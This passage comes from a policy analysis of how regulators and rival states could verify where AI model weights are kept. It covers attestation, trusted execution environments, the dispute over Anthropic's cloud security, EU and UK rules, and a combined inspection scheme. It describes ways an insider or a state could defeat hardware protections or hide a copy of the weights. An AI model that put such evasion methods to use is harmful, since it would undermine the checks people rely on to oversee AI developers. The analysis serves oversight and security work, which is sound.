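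Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety plans, shows that it considered going further. In February, its possible projects included studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. Another was to test a system in which even internal researchers reach models through a controlled interface instead of handling the weights. By April, Anthropic had started two different projects, a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving which weights produced an answer. It didn't explain why it left out the confidential computing study, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic considers the idea infeasible.

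The method for linking answers to weights, now called inference verification, has advanced furthest. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that a prototype runs on live traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also signs all the tokens passed between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless error. The purpose is to detect an attacker who has altered a model. If outsiders could check the results, the results would help show which model a service was running, but they wouldn't reveal copies that are never used to answer customers.

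Anthropic's view of isolated networks has also changed. In May 2026 it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had run test workloads in prototype environments and planned to deploy isolated systems for serving models in the near future. The tests focused on how much isolation reduces productivity, and Anthropic postponed work on matching physical security.

Another of Anthropic's goals could produce better evidence for a custody check. By January 2027, the company wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. An auditor could use these records to look for undeclared copies of model weights, if Anthropic granted access and someone else could confirm that the records were complete.

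Anthropic removes some details from the public version of these plans and gives the full text to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company calls the items in the plan public goals, not commitments.

Other developers have described similar aims. In 2024 OpenAI proposed that GPUs attest to their own state, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached an approved GPU. In 2025 it said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, which concerns prompts, not weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's for models with certain dangerous capabilities. These statements describe the companies' goals and contain no signed evidence that a particular machine has met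 them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025 the lack of such evidence led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its own security promises. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the case in four steps:

1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that weights under ASL-3 would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.
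2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access, and could have access logs altered.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a machine that was running the model.

Habryka supported the last step with Anthropic's own design paper, which recommends measures that data centres don't normally have. He took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too. He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver, though he didn't call its choice of hosts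 especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys its models, including the clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that nobody at the three companies could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton answered that a May 14 policy change dealt with the concern, because it had excluded "sophisticated insiders".

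Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at AI's current level of capability.

Much of the argument then was about who counted as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka and the people he consulted had taken this to mean perhaps 50 to 100 people at Anthropic. He estimated that the exception would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people if the definition also covered staff at the hosting companies.

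Karnofsky meant a narrower group, people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that access. On that reading, a technician who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic does promise in its policy to protect the weights from that person. His impression was that Anthropic kept this promise, but he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

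Habryka replied that his original objection then applied again. Most data-centre managers and executives presumably have no authorised access to the weights, so the promise would include protecting the weights from them, and he still thought some of them could get the weights out.

Another participant defended the clouds by citing Nitro and NCC Group's review, and argued that standing next to a server doesn't give someone access to its data. That is a good argument against the idea that an executive could walk up to a machine and copy a file, but it is weaker against a skilled team that can open the machine. The interposer experiments showed that such a team can defeat several commercial TEEs, although nobody has publicly extracted a frontier model this way.

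The participants disagreed on the basic facts. One believed that the weights already ran inside a tightly restricted TEE, which got its keys from a hardware security module only when needed. Habryka believed that Anthropic used ordinary data centres without such precautions. Neither could cite public evidence from the machines.

### What attestation could have settled

Attestation is better suited to this dispute than to most custody questions, because Anthropic owns the weights and the suspects are the companies that host them. Anthropic could have shown an auditor the attestation reports from its serving machines in each cloud, along with the key broker's rules and records. For servers with NVIDIA GPUs, this would have established whether the weights were used inside TEEs and whether the broker refused the key to other machines. If so, it would have been strong evidence that no cloud administrator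 read the weights through ordinary management software.

But Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips, which lack a confidential mode for customers. Nitro can attest to the software around Amazon's chips, but Amazon signs that evidence, and its executives are among the people under suspicion. An auditor would therefore have had good attestation reports for only part of the fleet.

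Even perfect reports would not have answered the physical part of Habryka's argument. An executive who could send a team into a data centre could also let the team install an interposer. Anthropic would have needed evidence about who opened the servers, such as camera footage and access logs that the cloud company couldn't alter. Habryka thought Anthropic probably had neither.

Attestation also couldn't have shown what the policy meant by "insider". Two auditors could have read the same reports and disagreed about whether Anthropic was keeping its promise, because one counted a cloud executive as an outside attacker and the other did not. A custody claim would avoid this problem if it specified whom the weights must be protected from, for example "any employee of the host, including its executives".

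Anthropic replaced the disputed policy in February 2026. The new version still commits it to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In October the company added goals for physical security at data centres because it is building more of its own. A cloud company's executives will not be able to reach weights kept in Anthropic's own data centres, but outside checkers will also lose the cloud company as an independent witness.

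## Proposals to use attestation in regulation and treaties

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published goals for protecting weights but no attestation reports to show they meet them, so a regulator that wanted such reports would have to require them. Policy researchers have proposed several ways to use attested hardware as evidence that a developer is following the rules. Most of these proposals concern how much computing power a developer uses for training, because laws already set thresholds for it. Only some also apply to the location of weights.

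### How ready the technology is

In an April 2026 study of hardware-level governance, Ansari reviewed proposals published since 2022 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Ansari rated each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype), or speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature and did not involve a formal survey of experts.

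*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second taxonomy, covers 20 mechanisms that apply while a model is answering users. It also draws on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five (71%) and differing by one step on the other two. That is reasonable agreement, but with such a small sample, one more disagreement would have lowered the match to 57%.

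| Mechanism | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting a developer's workloads on AI chips (April) | Requires R&D | Weak support for work across many GPUs; side channels; built-in cryptography that is hard to replace |
| Remote attestation tied to an operating licence (April) | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against a state with physical access | Signed firmware and hardware keys exist, but vendors built them for cloud security |
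| Attesting that a particular model produced an answer (September) | Near-term, roughly two to three years | The hardware is on sale, but none of the four companies offers it through its model service |

The first and third ratings differ mainly because Ansari asked in April whether attestation was good enough for a regulator to rely on, and in September whether companies already sold the necessary parts. Ansari blames the remaining delay in the third row on vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. Cohere, which was not among the four companies, began selling attested inference the same month, which supports that view.

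One of the reasons given in April is out of date. Ansari, citing a 2025 source, wrote that confidential computing could not yet cover several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can protect eight. The objection still applies to training runs that span thousands of servers.

*Beyond Training* also tests each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as the model's developer or the company that runs it. Attested inference was adequate against two of them, partly effective against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to three. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

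The April study also rated attestation of workloads a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary self-regulation, but applicable only "with caveats" to agreements between states. It rated physical inspection, which is possible today, a strong fit for treaties. The study is inconsistent about whether attestation is ready for domestic regulation. It describes the best-suited mechanisms as all deployable now or soon, but they include attestation, which it rates "requires R&D". Legislators would be safer relying on the "requires R&D" rating, since Ansari also warns them not to write laws that assume unfinished mechanisms already exist.

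### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, made by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is to seal each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Data would pass through this processor on its way in and out, so the processor could encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip had done. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source, and a group of governments could share control over updates.

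The processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved enclosures could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could use this to show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres, which is very close to a custody claim. Protection would start during training, so the model would never need to exist in plaintext outside an enclosure. But the guarantee would cover only models trained on these chips, and Petrie and colleagues expect some actors will always have other hardware.

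*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes starting with software in existing TEEs. Keys in the CPU and GPU would sign a record of the programs and data a developer used, and an auditor would compare the record with detailed logs. Later versions could use new firmware or a replacement network card, and eventually chip makers could build a guarantee processor into the chip.

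For the last step, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If the work started today, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks.

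Petrie and Aarne accept that TEE-based software is probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. The interposer experiments have since confirmed this. They think such software may still be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Any employee might report the plan, so the company could involve only a few people it trusted. They cite Volkswagen as an example of a larger deception, in which dozens of employees helped make cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

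A state could assign hundreds of specialists, all sworn to secrecy, to breaking a trusted execution environment (TEE). If it helped design or manufacture the hardware, it could also have planted a subtle flaw. Petrie and Aarne therefore see TEE-based software as a stopgap for agreements between rival states, which would need to back it up with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence work until better hardware is ready.

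A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for five people, 40% for 50 and 95% for 300. If a state's training and punishments reduced each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 300 people would be only 3%.

The argument for weaker domestic security is therefore strongest where cheating would take many people. Petrie and Aarne point out that evading a limit on chip use might mean altering thousands or millions of chips, while stealing data might require compromising only one. A developer needs perhaps five people to keep a secret copy of its weights, so TEE-based software gives a domestic regulator less assurance about where weights are kept than about computing power.

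### Official wording on confidential computing

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". They may use a different measure if they justify it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. The code's drafters wrote this part assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

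That clause calls for protection but doesn't require a developer to show its attestation reports to outsiders. It also covers only "unauthorised" access, so it presumably wouldn't cover a copy that the developer's own management ordered.

Another clause comes closer to a custody claim. It calls for a "secure internal registry" of every device and location that stores the weights. The developer doesn't have to include the registry, or any attestation reports, in the report it sends to the AI Office. That report describes the developer's security measures and explains how they meet its goals, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, but the code calls for such reviews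 only "as appropriate" and where the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) invited companies and researchers to suggest technologies for a research programme, but it made no rules. It defines attestation as evidence that a system is running approved hardware, software and weights. One research area covers ways to "verify that systems are running exactly the weights that have been approved". Another, "verifiable confidential compute", covers better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance. The government also asked what evidence or testing would build confidence in each technology.

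The British document doesn't specify who would do the verifying. It describes threats from attackers and AI agents, but not from a dishonest developer. None of its research areas covers evidence that no other copy of the weights exists.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), the industry group that Bursell directs, replied from the model owner's point of view. It described a "trust gap" between the owner and the company that runs the machines, and proposed closing it with attested key release. The consortium, which promotes this technology, considers contracts and certifications weaker than cryptographic proof, but in its main proposal the owner keeps the keys and sets the conditions for releasing them. It also suggested a standard format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA, which would also help outside checkers by making a mixed fleet easier to check.

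### What a customer, a regulator and a rival state each need

The three kinds of checker need different things from the same hardware:

| | Customer | Domestic regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating it must detect | The service reads its data or runs the wrong model | The developer hides a copy or runs unapproved software | The same, with help from the developer's government |
| Access it can demand | Whatever the contract allows | Documents, sites and staff, if the law provides for it | Whatever a treaty grants, plus its own intelligence |
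| Vendors it can trust | Usually AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, on their commercial reputation | The same companies, if it can question them and they have no large stake in the developer | None under the other side's control, unless its own experts can examine the chips |

Suppose a customer, a regulator and a rival state all receive a valid attestation report from the same machine, and each has reason to trust the software the report identifies. The customer can send its data, because it only needs to know about that machine. The regulator has evidence about one machine on the developer's list and can send someone to inspect it. The rival state has to consider that the chip maker's government might have ordered the company to sign a false report, so it learns little until its own specialists have tested sample chips.

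Some checkers don't fit a single column. A European regulator can set conditions for an American developer that sells in Europe, but it may have no right to enter a data centre in Texas, and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. It could demand documents as a domestic regulator would, but it would face the same difficulty with hardware as a foreign state.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that rivals could share hardware by having several manufacturers each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip and comparing the processors' results. If the manufacturers came from rival countries, neither side could falsify a result alone. However, any one manufacturer could then use its processor to sabotage the chip.

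### A combined scheme

A regulator would need other evidence for the copies that attestation can't reach. The highest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe already combines attestation with short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring, according to Ansari. Petrie and colleagues would add rewards for whistleblowers, financial intelligence and conventional spying. For a domestic regulator checking weight custody, these elements could fit together as follows:

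1. **Declaration.** The developer gives the regulator a registry like the one in the EU code, listing every version of the model, every place that has stored it and every chip that may run it. A named executive signs it.
2. **Attestation.** The declared machines send reports to the regulator. An outside custodian shares control of the decryption key, so the developer can't approve new software alone.
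3. **Inspections.** Inspectors arrive at short notice, match the chips to the registry, and look for servers and drives that aren't on it.
4. **Records.** The regulator compares the registry with chip makers' sales, cloud bills, network logs and backup schedules.
5. **Interviews.** Investigators question engineers separately about who handled checkpoints, backups and test copies. Employees who report a hidden copy receive protection and a reward.
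6. **Penalties.** The developer and the executive face penalties for a false declaration. The developer also pays if it fails to keep the required evidence, so that losing a log isn't cheaper than handing it over.

Attestation of the serving machines would let inspectors spend more of their time at training sites, research clusters and storage rooms.

The regulator would also need a rule for missing reports, because AI hardware often breaks. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, and that hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, the 80,000-GPU fleet in the earlier example would have about 43 interruptions a day. A developer could claim that a machine it had tampered with had failed or been lost. Developers should therefore have to keep failed parts, especially drives, until an inspector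 has seen them.

The other elements would have to find the terabyte drive in the drawer. Suppose that within a year inspections have a 5% chance of exposing it, records 15% and interviews 20%. If these chances are independent, the total is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 35%

Penalties have to make up for the remaining uncertainty. A developer that cared only about money would be deterred if:

penalty > value of the hidden copy / chance of discovery

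If the copy were worth $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $280 million. With inspections alone, it would have to exceed $2 billion.

The scheme would be weaker between rival states, because a government can coach its engineers before an interview and no court can fine it. Petrie and colleagues would compensate with an international register of powerful chips, monitoring of chip factories, and reverse engineering of samples. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same project, covers these uses between states in more detail.

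Deterrence would then depend on how the other side responded to cheating. In Petrie and colleagues' simple model, an agreement holds under three conditions. The other side must detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less. Both sides must believe that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Finally, neither side can value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Detection that early is plausible for a large secret training run, but much less so for a hidden copy of the weights, which a state could keep unused until it needed it.

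### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate 1% to 2% in extra costs ordinarily, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. The overhead of about 3% for well-configured serving is within the 5% limit, but the 10% to 13% measured for 16-bit training exceeds it, and the overhead for large training runs would probably be higher. A regulator could require attestation only for serving at first, but it would then have none for training, when plaintext copies arise most easily.

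Staff may be scarcer than computing power. The EU code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people for all its work. Stationing five resident inspectors at each of the 22 sites in the earlier example would take 110 people for a single developer. The developer could pay for them, but the regulator would still have to find that many specialists.

Developers will also object that checks expose their secrets. The early version of Petrie and Aarne's scheme has this problem, because auditors would read detailed logs of the software and data used in training. Petrie and Aarne propose that automated checks later replace the auditors and release only a signed result. They estimate that basic checks would take about four person-years to develop and more sophisticated ones at least ten. Ansari doubts that any design can fully satisfy both sides, because perfect privacy and perfect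 verification conflict.

A custody check would require a developer to disclose fewer secrets than a check on training methods, but the registry would still be sensitive because a thief could use its list of every place that stores the weights. The regulator could read the registry at the developer's offices and take away only a hash of it, so a break-in at the regulator would reveal no locations.

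Countries that import chips may refuse hardware that a foreign power can switch off. Petrie and colleagues reply that hardware that only verifies claims gives states no coercive power they don't already have. Their argument applies to attestation reports but not to joint control of a decryption key, because a custodian can withhold its share. Rival states might therefore agree to exchange reports and logs but not key shares. This arrangement would leave each state free to approve its own software.

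The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. Ansari warns that proposals ignoring determined adversaries can create "a false sense of security" and delay better ones. A minister told that 87.6 million attestation reports arrived in a year with no failures might see little reason to pay for searches and interviews.

Petrie and Aarne answer that a check doesn't have to be perfect if it makes the risks and effort of cheating outweigh the benefits. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less attractive through impromptu inspections. The treaty's history supports the objection more than their reply. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. British and American teams first visited the programme's sites in 1991.

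Ansari offers a different reply, borrowed from nuclear inspections. The hardware only has to leave evidence of tampering, and even a state can't afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time without being noticed. This reply works well for enforcing limits on computing power but poorly for verifying custody, because a single successful attack can release the weights.

If the regulator states exactly what its evidence covers, ministers are less likely to mistake its reports for proof that no other copy of the weights exists. It might announce that 9,960 of 10,000 declared servers ran approved software in March, that inspectors visited three of 22 sites, and that it has no evidence about copies made before January.
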